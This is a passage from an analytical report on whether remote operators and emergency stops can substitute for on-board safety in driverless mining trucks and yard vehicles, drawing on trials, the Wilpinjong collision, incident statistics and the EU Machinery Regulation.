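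Delay does not always vary less on a private network than on a public one. In the drone trials, the delay to commands varied by an average of 24 milliseconds on the private network and 11 on the public one. The researchers could not explain the difference, because traffic and radio conditions also differed between the trials. In a working underground mine, the delay on a 5G network varied by at most 11 milliseconds, according to *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot in Industrial Subterranean Mines* (2026). That test used a single robot, so it does not show how the network would perform with dozens of trucks sending video at once.

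Drivers in simulated remote vehicles can generally steer if the sensor data reaches them within 100 milliseconds. Their performance falls quickly beyond that, and steering becomes nearly impossible above 500, according to the studies summarised in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025). *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) isolates the effect of delay by using an automatic controller to keep a simulated car in its lane, with 30 runs at each delay. Lane keeping worsened with delay, but not in proportion to it. The controller always reacts the same way, so the results leave out human error and a human driver's ability to adapt.

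By the 100-millisecond standard, even the 190-millisecond video delay on commercial 5G is too long. The Swiss train drivers nevertheless handled most tasks with a delay of about 500 milliseconds at up to 30 km/h. The longer delay was workable because rails hold a locomotive on course, so the delay affects only when it starts and stops. A yard tractor or haul truck can drift out of its lane while the driver waits for the picture. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* considers its own system safe only below 20 km/h. That is about the speed limit in freight yards with driverless vehicles, but half the 40 km/h at which many haul trucks travel.

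Delay affects a remote emergency stop less because the command only travels one way. In the test-track measurement reported earlier, the stop manoeuvre began about 0.07 seconds after the operator pressed the button. But an operator who relies on a camera also sees the danger late. The stopping distances calculated earlier are for a person with a direct view, and a picture that is 0.2 seconds old adds 2.2 metres at 40 km/h.

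### What the Swiss train drivers saw

The Swiss trials also measured what operators could recognise on a screen. In February and March 2024, 24 train drivers moved a real locomotive around a shunting yard from a desk in Zurich, several kilometres away. They had three large monitors with a panoramic view and a smaller one that showed the area just in front of the locomotive. An engine driver and a supervisor rode on the locomotive and could stop it at any time.

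The drivers succeeded in at least 91% of attempts at several tasks, including approaching another rail vehicle and stopping short of the buffers at the end of a track. They did much worse at spotting a drag shoe, a small metal device that railway staff place on a rail to hold wagons still. They recognised it in time in 25% of daytime runs and 17% of night runs, even though each driver had practised by day before driving at night.

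Drivers spotted obstacles at distances ranging from about 192 metres, for a high-visibility vest standing in for a person on the track, to about nine metres, for a drag shoe. At 30 km/h, a locomotive covers nine metres in about a second. The screens sometimes showed a red stop signal as white. Drivers failed to work out the locomotive's exact position in one in three of the tasks that required it.

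Rappo and colleagues recommend that remote operators of future systems be able to recognise signals, switch positions and small obstacles at least 100 metres ahead at speeds up to 30 km/h. The system they tested did not meet this requirement for drag shoes, and they called its picture adequate for the trials but not for commercial use. Even 100 metres can leave little margin. For example, a locomotive that slows at only 0.5 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop from 30 km/h if the operator takes two seconds to react and there is a further half-second delay.

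A vest held upright is about the easiest version of a person to recognise. The German accident insurers tell site operators to expect people who are sitting or lying down, and a fitter kneeling behind a hose would probably look more like the drag shoe. Remote operators also have trouble judging distance because, as Muthakana and colleagues point out, a flat picture lacks natural depth cues.

A sharper picture helps, but it takes more data, which can increase the delay. Rappo and colleagues advise against reducing the delay at the expense of picture quality, and suggest lowering the resolution of the side screens while the locomotive moves. In trials of remotely driven dozers described by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, picture quality mattered most, and reproducing the dozer's motion for the operator did not help further. But the train drivers missed the feel of the locomotive, and the researchers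 recommend a control lever that shakes when the wheels slip. The difference may come from the kind of work. An operator pushing earth with a dozer at low speed has time to see what is happening, while the operator of a truck that starts to slide on a wet ramp does not.

When the Swiss system lost its connection for more than a second, it cut the locomotive's driving power. It applied the brakes only after three seconds, by which time the locomotive could have travelled 25 metres at 30 km/h. That delay was acceptable with two people on board, but not for a vehicle with nobody to take over.

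### How long it takes to take over

An operator who has been busy with one vehicle has to work out where another is, what it is about to do and who is around it before controlling it. Most measurements of this delay come from people in the driving seats of partly automated cars. Rudin and colleagues summarise an analysis of many such studies, in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take control after the car alerted them. Individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government publication, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds.

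Takeover times vary, so a safety case that uses the average will allow too little time for many takeovers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed research on how much time a car should give its driver to take over, and identified this variation as the main difficulty. At 40 km/h, a truck travels 30 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 220 metres in 19.79 seconds.

People in a car can at least feel it move and look out of the window. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average. In that time a vehicle travels 29 metres at 20 km/h and 59 metres at 40 km/h. Reading and typing are a normal part of a mine controller's job. Controllers interviewed for research cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had to write shift reports and justify their decisions, although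 the fleet system already recorded much of this.

Earlier alerts would help. In an aviation experiment that Rudin and colleagues describe, a cockpit display warned pilots of a possible collision either six or ten minutes ahead. The pilots could change course in under a minute but still preferred the ten-minute warning, because it let them watch the situation before acting. The operator of a truck approaching a crossing has a few seconds. If the vehicle misses a danger, the operator gets no alert, so the time needed to notice it adds to every figure above.

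### The collision at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a remotely supervised dozer reversed into an occupied excavator at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes in detail how the supervision failed.

Semi-autonomous dozers were pushing rock off the coal along parallel slots, in an area about 300 by 135 metres. A trainee was supervising three of them from a control trailer while an experienced operator instructed. The screen showed four camera views from the dozer the trainee had selected and two small views from each of the others.

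The excavator was working in the same area, between the backs of the slots and the rock face behind them. Its operator scraped loose rock off the face and piled it into a bank that separated the excavator from the dozers. At the start of the shift, the operator had seen a bank behind slot 16. After the meal break, the operator, the trainee and the trainer discussed the afternoon's work but not the position of each dozer. The excavator operator believed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end. One was still working in slot 16, in the north, out of sight behind a heap of excavated material.

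At 1:30 pm the excavator operator resumed work, moving south along the bank. The trainee was watching one of the two southern dozers. When the other dozer stopped pushing, the trainee selected it and began looking for the fault. Meanwhile, the excavator reached the point behind slot 16 where the bank was missing, and moved into the slot with its back to the dozer.

The dozer reversed into the excavator at about 1:40 pm and pushed the 120-tonne machine about a metre and a half sideways, into the foot of the rock face. It kept reversing and struck the excavator several more times because it had not yet reached its programmed position. The excavator operator called the control trailer, but the radio channel was busy. By the time the operator had switched channels and got through, the dozer had stopped by itself. Its tracks had lost traction, and after five seconds of slipping its control system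 registered a fault. About 14 seconds had passed since the first contact. The operator was not injured but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

The trainee had little chance of seeing the excavator. The control trailer's map did not show it because one tracking system was not installed on the excavator and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. The cameras meant to show the whole area had not been reset, and their picture shared a screen with another system. The digital boundaries did not trigger an alarm because the excavator was allowed inside them. Inspections had also missed the gap in the bank.

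The dozer was slow enough for a person to stop it in a short distance, but the two people in the control trailer were occupied with another machine. When the mine went from one dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, its risk assessment did not cover whether the extra machines needed extra protection. The assessment listed collision avoidance for manned machines as a possible measure, but the mine had decided that this was not reasonably practicable.

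After the collision, the mine installed a system that lets the excavator and the dozers track each other's positions by satellite. If a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre, the system gives an alert, and at 20 metres it stops the dozer. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the slot where that dozer is working. An operator can override a stop for 30 seconds to move a dozer away.

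Everyone who enters the area must now carry a portable stop device that halts every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. The area's diagonal is about 330 metres, so one device covers all of it. The excavator operator had their back to the dozer and would probably not have used such a device before the first contact, but could have used it to stop the pushing within a few seconds, without a radio call. The mine also required at least two slots between manned machines and a working dozer, and gave the area cameras their own screen.

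With these systems in place, the mine stopped requiring earth banks inside the area. The automatic stop protects better than a trainee's attention, and it does not wear away during the shift as the bank did. But it depends on working equipment on the excavator, where a broken sensor had disabled one tracking system before the collision. The mine therefore added the new systems to the checks that control room staff make before they start work.

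### How many vehicles can one person handle?

The trainee at Wilpinjong had three machines, while a controller of driverless haul trucks has about 25. The controller plans the trucks' work and deals with whatever goes wrong. Network outages, sliding trucks and breakdowns can all happen at once. People in the pit contact the controller by radio, by telephone and in person, and somebody using one channel cannot tell when the controller is busy on another.

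Research cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found controllers commonly working up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without even a toilet break. Often nobody was available to relieve them, and shifts ran beyond the scheduled 12 hours. Mines struggle to recruit controllers, so those they have work harder, and some burn out and leave. One controller described the work as "relentless". The researchers do not connect these conditions to particular collisions, but tired people with crowded screens are poor at the kind of watching the substitution claim requires.

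A simple calculation shows how quickly the demands of several vehicles start to collide. Suppose that each vehicle asks for help once an hour, at random, and that each request takes three minutes. A vehicle then needs help for a share *p* = 0.05 of the time. If one operator has *n* vehicles, the chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

When one vehicle gets into trouble, the chance that at least one of the others also needs the operator is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

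| Vehicles per operator | Two or more need help at once | Total in a 12-hour shift | Operator needed by another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 24 minutes | 23% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 41 minutes | 30% |
| 25 | 36% | More than 4 hours | 71% |

The first four rows match the numbers of tractors per operator that Fernride has used or planned. Going from four to eight vehicles doubles the work but quadruples the overlap. Twenty-five vehicles would create 75 minutes of work an hour, which is more than one person can do, so trucks in a fleet that size must need hands-on help far less often.

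The two percentage columns matter for different operator jobs. If the vehicles wait safely for an answer, an overlap only causes delay. If the operator is supposed to catch dangers that the vehicles miss, the last column sets a minimum for *s*, the chance that stops and remote operators fail in a dangerous encounter. With three vehicles each, operators would be needed elsewhere in about 10% of cases. For the earlier invented fleet, with 3,000 dangerous encounters a year, that means nobody would be watching in nearly 300 of them, whereas the original example assumed that stops and operators would fail in three.

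Requests are also easier to handle when they arrive at random than when they arrive together. A rain shower or a network outage can make many vehicles need help in the same minute, and the operator's radio is then likely to be busy too.

According to Rudin and colleagues, companies can find a workable number of vehicles per operator by measuring how often operators are overloaded or by raising the number step by step in tests until something fails. The second method is simpler and works well for frequent problems such as slow answers. It works poorly for rare ones, because a few weeks of testing are unlikely to catch a dangerous event that coincides with a distracted operator once in 10,000 hours. Hospitals have faced the same choice with nurses. In one study that the same review cites, wards with eight patients per nurse, the highest ratio compared, had the lowest costs and the highest death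 rate.

Giving the operator less to do for each vehicle also helps. Muthakana and colleagues report that steering by joystick does not scale to several vehicles, so developers are working on commands that leave the steering to the vehicle. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 people use three kinds of command for automated vehicles stuck at road works, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. Participants preferred planning a path and found it the easiest to use. They resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance, in which the operator also sets the course the vehicle follows, so the choice of command can change how many vehicles one person can serve.

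### Vehicles that are already standing still

Companies that run remote centres have a good answer to most of these difficulties. Rudin and colleagues report that, according to developers, their vehicles request help, receive it and begin to act on it while at a complete stop. A half-second delay then hardly matters, and an operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene has time to do so. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls this kind of guidance remote assistance and mentions a company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time.

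The experiments support the reply. On the test track where Majstorovic and colleagues measured the emergency stop, a driverless taxi met a construction site, stopped and asked for help. The operator got it past the obstacle in all 14 attempts, with passengers on board. In seven attempts, the operator drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In the other seven, the operator clicked six or seven points along the way, the taxi's computer turned them into a smooth path and checked it, and the operator approved the path before the taxi moved. The system allowed up to 36 km/h, but the operator rarely exceeded 5 km/h, about walking pace. One experienced operator did all the runs on a private network, with a safety driver in the taxi, but the low speed also left plenty of room for error.

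The operator still has to see who is near the vehicle before it moves off. A forward-facing camera will not show a mechanic at the rear wheel. Rappo and colleagues recommend additional cameras to cover blind spots and the area behind the locomotive, and the EU's new machinery rules require a supervisor to have a view of the area before moving a machine.

The reply also depends on the vehicle having detected a problem and stopped. That assumption is justified for the backup claim but not for the substitution claim. At Wilpinjong, the system drew the trainee's attention to the dozer that had stopped pushing, as it was designed to do. The dozer in slot 16 had detected no problem, and nobody was looking at it.

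## What does the accident record show?

The collision at Wilpinjong and the other cases so far explain how protections fail, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires counts of both incidents and operating hours, and few people outside the mining companies have both. In 2020, about fifteen years after driverless haul trucks began work, Pascoe (2020), in *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, still described a doctoral thesis as the first evaluation of its kind.

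### One mine, 998 incidents

Pascoe and the thesis's two supervisors then published an analysis in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* (2022). It covers one Western Australian mine over the financial years 2014 to 2018, while driverless trucks were replacing manned ones. Of the 1,223 incidents they reviewed in the mine's database, 998 involved a haul truck. Manned trucks had 566 of these, or 968 per million hours driven, and driverless trucks had 432, or 866 per million. These rates imply about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless ones.

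The driverless rate is 11% lower, but chance could account for a gap of that size. If incidents occur independently, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.79 to 1.01, which just includes 1, meaning no difference. The mix of incidents changed much more than the total. The table gives counts for several kinds of incident, with rates per million hours in brackets.

| Kind of incident | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
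|---|---|---|
| Somebody hurt | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 |
| Contact with the crusher | 24 (41) | 1 (2) |
| Slide or lane breach | 20 (34) | 190 (381) |
| System detected a possible collision | No such category | 135 (271) |
| All incidents, including other kinds | 566 (968) | 432 (866) |

Injuries almost disappeared with driverless trucks. The most common injuries on the manned trucks were to backs, shoulders and necks, which the study links to heavy loading, rough roads and long hours in the seat. The three people hurt by driverless trucks were all technicians. One was lifting a refuelling hose, one was testing a truck when its retarder (a brake for long descents) engaged suddenly, and one touched a spinning laser scanner that looked stationary.

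Excluding injuries, the driverless trucks had a higher incident rate than the manned trucks, at about 860 per million hours against 735. However, three-quarters of the driverless trucks' incidents were lane breaches or possible collisions that the system detected. A computer can log every such event, but a driver who drifts briefly out of a lane may not report it, so the manned count is probably too low.

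The mine's filing system distorted the count in the other direction. Pascoe knew of some truck incidents that were missing from a search of the health and safety records. They appeared only when the search included incidents with a financial impact, the category in which staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless ones. A mine that counts only its safety records would miss collisions that look like financial losses because nobody was in the truck, but that could have killed someone in a pick-up.

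### The fall of more than 90%

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, citing the same study, identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar and report that its incident rate fell by more than 90% while autonomous haulage was being introduced. The figures differ because the rates of 968 and 866 are for manned and driverless trucks over the whole period, while the 91% fall is the change in the rate for the whole site, including both kinds of truck, from the first year to the last.

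The site's yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours. The rate rose after 2014, then fell to 8% below its 2014 level by 2017. Nearly all of the 91% fall therefore comes from the final year, and that year's figure does not fit the rest of the study.

The study gives the site's average rate over the five years as 921, which is impossible because it is higher than all five yearly rates. If that average and the first four yearly rates are right, the last year's rate must have been above 921, and the site's record got worse. The incident counts also cast doubt on the last year's reported rate of 51 per million hours. Pascoe and colleagues describe driverless incidents as increasing while manned ones declined. If driverless incidents increased every year, at least 87 of the 432 happened in the last year. At 51 per million hours, 87 incidents would take 1.7 million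 truck hours, but the trucks ran only about 1.1 million in all five years.

The yearly rates may use a different count of hours, which the study does not explain. Until somebody reconciles the numbers, the 11% gap is better supported than the 91% figure, which a safety case should not cite.

Mining companies report gains of about the same size from their own data. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, Rio Tinto told an industry forum in 2023 that near misses differed tenfold between its autonomous and manned sites. AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* reports that BHP's chief technical officer, Laura Tyler, said potentially fatal near misses had fallen 90% at Jimblebar and Newman.

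These are company figures, and the published accounts omit the underlying counts. Rio Tinto compares different mines, and those with autonomous trucks may also have wider roads or less traffic. The figures could still be roughly right, because traffic control is probably best at preventing the incidents that companies class as near misses between vehicles. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, the hourly rate of contact between trucks and other machines fell by about 70%.

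A simulation with a similar result adds no independent support. *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) compared a mine with manned trucks, one with one driverless truck in five, and a fully driverless mine. A collision was 91.7% less likely in the fully driverless mine than in the manned one. But the researchers had set the accident rate for the fully driverless mine at 1% of the historical rate, because they assumed that automation removes human error. The simulation can help find where collisions cluster, mainly at busy intersections, but it cannot show how much safer driverless trucks are.

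### Who dies in accidents with manned trucks

Judging whether driverless trucks save lives requires a baseline for fatal accidents. *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?* (Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) covers the 91 fatal haul truck accidents at American mines from 2005 to 2018, an average of 6.5 a year.

| What happened | Fatal accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The truck hit its surroundings, for example by driving over an edge | 49 | 54% |
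| The truck hit a person on foot | 14 | 15% |
| Somebody fell from a truck or met a hazard that it created | 10 | 11% |
| The truck and another vehicle collided | 8 | 9% |
| Other | 10 | 11% |

The driver lost control of the truck in 29 of the 49 accidents in the top row, and part of the truck failed in 15.

Drivers still die in truck accidents at mines. *May 19, 2025 Fatality* (2025), an alert from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), describes a truck that went through an earth bank and over a drop of about 12 metres. MSHA's *August 25, 2025 Fatality* (2025) and *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025) describe trucks that went over earth banks and into flooded pits. MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026) reports that a driver died when two haul trucks collided.

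Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, and another in August 2018. In the 2018 incident, a driver lost control of a fully loaded truck on a long ramp with a slope of 8 to 10% and crashed into the earth bank, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*.

All these drivers died because they were in the truck. In October 2017, however, a 340-ton haul truck ran over a van carrying nine miners and killed two of them, MSHA reports. Taking the driver out of the truck would not have protected the people in the van.

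### Deaths and injuries with driverless vehicles

The strongest safety claims come from suppliers. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on a trade website, gives Caterpillar's figure of 90 million miles without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). It adds that autonomous vehicles in general have caused no such injuries over millions of hours.

Regulators' published records do not contradict the claim about deaths. The Western Australian cases that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe include collisions, near misses and minor injuries, but no deaths. The Queensland operator whose excavator was hit at Goonyella in 2023 was unhurt. The Government of British Columbia's weekly summaries identify autonomous trucks. In February 2025, an empty one slid about 100 metres down a ramp and hit another that was waiting, and the entry mentions no injury.

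These records cover a few jurisdictions, so they do not establish that no driverless haul truck has ever killed anyone. At about 5 am on 24 July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). Xinhua does not state whether the truck had a driver, so the death cannot yet be included in either count.

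How an accident is classified matters even when the truck is known to be autonomous. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine in Western Australia, an electrical worker was maintaining a loaded autonomous truck when it moved unexpectedly and crushed a light vehicle parked beside it. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports that nobody was hurt and that autonomous or remote operation was not believed to be the cause. If someone in the light vehicle had been killed, a company could still have claimed that its autonomous system had killed nobody. That claim would be accurate about the driving software, but a safety case has to cover everyone who works around the trucks, including during maintenance.

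The union and BHP disagree about when the 2025 collision and rollover at Escondida happened. The union dated the collision to 25 August and the rollover to the week before, but BHP replied that one of the incidents had taken place in March. Reuters reported that BHP also said the collision with the shovel had put nobody at risk and that the company was still investigating. BHP's statement does not make clear whether the shovel had an operator in its cab.

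The dates matter because BHP had announced in July that it had finished a five-year introduction of 33 autonomous trucks and eight drills at Escondida Norte, part of the mine. Two serious accidents in about a week, a month after that announcement, would be stronger evidence of a fault in the newly completed system than two accidents five months apart. BHP also said it had trained more than 4,800 workers in its automation process, but that figure doesn't show whether the training worked.

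China has about two-thirds of the world's autonomous haul trucks, and its public accident record consists mostly of statements by mine operators. A manager at the Heidaigou mine told China Daily that its 17 driverless trucks had covered 710,000 kilometres without an accident after safety officers left the cabs in May 2023. If the trucks averaged 20 km/h, they drove for about 36,000 hours. At the rate Pascoe and colleagues found, they would have had about 31 incidents. Heidaigou may be a safer mine, but more likely its manager did not count events such as lane breaches and sudden stops as accidents. The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence of safety without a public register in which a death would have to appear.

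There are hardly any accident figures for ports, yards and warehouses. The claim of zero deaths does not hold for all driverless vehicles on closed sites, since a laser-guided vehicle crushed a warehouse worker to death in Washington State.

### What the records leave out

Even regulators who publish incidents rarely publish the data needed to calculate a rate. The Government of British Columbia listed 14 incidents for the week of 15 to 21 September 2025. Two involved autonomous haul trucks. One truck veered off course on a wet road and stopped in the opposite lane, and the other had a burning tyre. In one of the other incidents, a driver broke a collarbone when a trailer rolled over. The list does not give the number of trucks of each kind or their hours, so readers cannot tell whether two out of 14 is many or few.

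Bellanca and colleagues studied only fatal accidents because American data on other accidents and near misses are less complete or not available. Counts of deaths are the most reliable because deaths are hard to hide or misfile, but they are so rare that a single mine can learn little from its own fatality record.

The Western Australian study also has limitations. It covers one mine with one product, its researchers had to interpret each incident description, and they accept that staff may not have reported every incident. The lead researcher works in the state's mining industry and has helped introduce an autonomous haulage system. That experience probably improved the analysis, but it is another reason to want a second study from a different mine.

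### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose that fatal accidents occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *N* hours is

*P*(none) = e^(−*rN*).

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* hours without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*N*. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one death by then would have been more than 95%.

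The 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill, which The Construction Index reported on in November 2026, are a realistic example of a fleet. If each truck runs 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 468,000. One year without a death would show only that the death rate is probably below 6.4 per million hours, and ten such years would lower that limit to 0.64.

Comparing this with manned trucks requires dividing the American count of 6.5 fatal accidents a year by hours, which Bellanca and colleagues do not have. The table therefore uses three assumed totals for the manned trucks' hours. The last two columns show how long a driverless fleet would have to run without a death before the upper limit on its fatal accident rate fell to the manned rate.

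| Assumed manned hours a year | Manned fatal accidents per million hours | Driverless hours needed without a death | Years for 78 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.26 | 12 million | 25 |
| 50 million | 0.13 | 23 million | 49 |
| 100 million | 0.065 | 46 million | 99 |

No single mine can therefore show from its own death record that driverless trucks are safer, even if it never has a death. The evidence from a port would be even weaker. After a year without a death, Felixstowe's 34 tractors, at the same 6,000 hours each, would have an upper limit of about 15 deaths per million hours.

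Pooling fleets gives a tighter limit on the death rate. Based on GlobalData's counts, and again assuming 6,000 hours per truck, autonomous haul trucks outside China ran about 20 million hours between July 2024 and July 2026. If none of them killed anyone, the limit is 0.15 deaths per million hours, close to the manned rate in the middle row. Adding China raises the total to about 46 million hours and, if there were still no deaths, lowers the limit to 0.065. That would be good evidence that autonomous trucks kill fewer people than manned ones, but China accounts for more than half of those hours, and some of the trucks counted may still have had drivers.

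A single death would also raise the limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so the unanswered question about the Peak Downs truck could matter to a worldwide estimate. If only half of all deaths became known, the limit for a record with no deaths would double to 6/*N*. The rule assumes that the hours are alike, so hours on separate haul roads are poor evidence for a yard where tractors share the road with people.

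Caterpillar's record is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Ninety million miles at an average of 20 km/h is about 7 million hours, which gives a limit of roughly 0.4 deaths per million hours, above all three assumed death rates for manned trucks. The manned trucks in the Western Australian study injured 233 people per million hours. If only one in a hundred of those injuries had kept somebody off work, manned trucks would have caused about 17 lost-time injuries in 7 million hours. With 17 expected, zero would hardly ever occur by chance, but Caterpillar's claim of zero still depends on which injuries it attributes to its trucks.

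### What produced the gains?

The fall in injuries is real, but the empty cab explains most of it, so it does not show that emergency stops and remote operators were the cause. A driver who is not in the truck cannot hurt their back when a shovel drops rock into it. An empty cab would also have prevented more than half of the American deaths. Even if driverless trucks had no stop button or control room and went over edges as often as manned ones, they would have prevented the deaths in most of the 49 fatal accidents in which a truck hit its surroundings.

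This gain does not extend to people outside the truck. At most 22 of the 91 American accidents involved a truck hitting a person on foot or another vehicle, the kind of accident that stops and remote operators are supposed to prevent. Because these accidents are less common, an improvement is harder to show statistically. At 50 million manned hours a year, their rate is about 0.03 per million hours, so a driverless fleet would need some 95 million hours without a death to show that it was safer for people outside the cab.

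Traffic control explains much of the remaining improvement at the Western Australian mine. With permission lines in place, failures to give way to another truck fell from 74 to none. Fixed lanes into the crusher reduced contacts there from 24 to one. Both gains came from trucks keeping accurately to a planned path, an ability the substitution claim leaves unproved.

Having fewer people on the road may also have helped, but nobody has published how many hours manned vehicles spent near the trucks before and after automation. The change is probably smaller than the phrase "driverless mine" suggests. According to AMSJ, BHP's South Flank mine had 41 autonomous trucks working among about 185 other machines.

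In the 135 incidents where the system detected a possible collision, automatic stops, which don't need a person to press a button, probably prevented some of the vehicles from hitting each other. After the 2014 collision with the water cart, mines in the state gained another automatic function, which predicts where other vehicles are heading so that a truck can slow down earlier.

Stops also caused incidents. Trucks stopped immediately when they lost their network link, which often took them out of their lanes. Pascoe and colleagues connect 38 incidents with lost communications. The trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a lane divider or a vehicle, and some slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. To compensate, staff cleared objects from the road and set speed limits in wet weather.

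Remote operators appear in the study mostly when something went wrong. Controllers had to tip some loads remotely when a truck's assignment failed, sometimes while the crusher's light was red. Trucks also reversed over earth banks that were missing from the mine's digital map. Their sensors had detected the banks, but somebody had overridden the detection because the map showed nothing there. This picture is one-sided because an incident database usually omits incidents that a controller prevented.

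Collision counts measure only the product *h* × *v* × *s*, so they cannot show how well the stops work. Suppose two mines each have one collision per million truck-hours. The first has 1,000 dangerous encounters in that time, and its protections fail in one of every 1,000. The second has ten encounters, and its protections fail in one of every ten. If the second mine's trucks moved to the first mine's roads, they would have 100 collisions per million hours.

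A mine could separate the effect of remote stops from that of the truck's own braking, using data it probably already has. For each stop that a person triggered, it could replay the truck's log and check whether the truck was already braking. The number of stops where it was not would be the first direct measure of what remote stops contribute. The near-miss and injury figures from BHP, Rio Tinto and Caterpillar combine both effects.

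## Do safety standards and laws accept the substitution?

Accident data cannot yet show how much remote stops and remote operators contribute to safety, so regulators have had to decide how far a site may rely on them. The main rules accept them as a backup to the vehicle's own safety functions. The clearest rule on whether they can replace those functions is in a European Union law that applies from January 2027. It requires a self-driving machine to perform its own safety functions and does not allow a remote supervisor to perform them instead. An enclosed zone can replace the machine's ability to detect people only if guards or protective devices secure the zone's edge. A permit system and a sign at the gate would probably not be enough.

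### Design first, then protection, then warnings

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to address hazards in a fixed order. They must first eliminate hazards through design, or reduce them as far as design allows. They must then protect people from the remaining risks, for example with guards or sensors. Finally, they must tell users about any risks that are still left and any training or protective equipment they need.

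For a port tractor, a low top speed belongs to the first step, a scanner that stops the tractor to the second, and a rule that keeps pedestrians off the tractor lanes to the third. Many of the measures that make a mine or yard a closed site, such as permits, escorts and radio calls, resemble the third step. Manufacturers may use that step only after reducing the risk as far as they can with the first two.

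Engineers call the emergency stop a complementary measure because it adds to the guards and sensors of the second step. ISO 13850, the international emergency stop standard, has long treated it this way, and its 2015 edition does not allow designers to use an emergency stop in place of safeguards or other safety functions. The Machinery Regulation likewise calls emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

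A guard protects people whether or not anyone is paying attention, but an emergency stop works only after somebody notices the danger and presses the button. By then the person in danger may already be within the stopping distance. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

This rule does not cover a truck driving along a road, so it does not settle the matter against the substitution claim. The backup sentence is in the Regulation's section on stopping, and a later section on mobile machines states that the stopping section "does not apply to the travelling function". The sentence therefore covers the tipping body of a haul truck or the lifting gear of a container carrier, but not the vehicles' travel. Lawmakers probably saw no need for it there because a driver already has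 a brake pedal and mobile machines have their own braking rules. Any argument against the substitution claim under the Regulation has to rely on its rules for autonomous machines instead.

### What a remote supervisor may do

Those rules are new. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Regulation's preamble cites a 2020 European Commission report, which found that existing product safety law, including the directive, had gaps in dealing with artificial intelligence and robotics.

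The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode that ensures all its essential safety functions, in the area where it travels and works, "without permanent interaction of an operator". A tractor that steers itself but relies on a person at a screen to notice pedestrians does not fit this definition.

The person at the screen is a supervisor, who watches from a distance and not all the time. The supervisor may do only three things:

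- stop the machine;
- start it;
- move it to a safe position and a safe state.

The system may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. It must also alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

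The most important rule for the substitution claim is that the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. If a supervisor restarts a tractor without noticing a fitter crouching in front of it, the tractor's own protection must still keep it from hitting the fitter. In terms of the collision rate *h* × *v* × *s*, a manufacturer cannot leave *v*, the chance that the vehicle's own protection fails, at 1 and rely on the supervisor to keep *s* low.

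Other provisions cover failures that have already occurred at mines outside Europe. The Regulation prohibits hazardous situations caused by the loss, fluctuation or return of a network connection. It lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human action only if this creates no hazard. The truck that backed into the excavator at Goonyella when communications returned would probably have broken both rules, as would the two trucks that drove off in December 2019 while workers were about to board them. The Regulation does not prescribe a method, so a manufacturer could latch the stop, detect people near the truck or use another solution.

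The Regulation also requires manufacturers to take ergonomic principles into account, including avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A safety case that needs one controller to watch 25 trucks through a 12-hour shift conflicts with that principle. But the rules for supervisors set no limit on the number of machines per person, so inspectors would have to argue from the principle case by case.

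### Three difficulties with the wording

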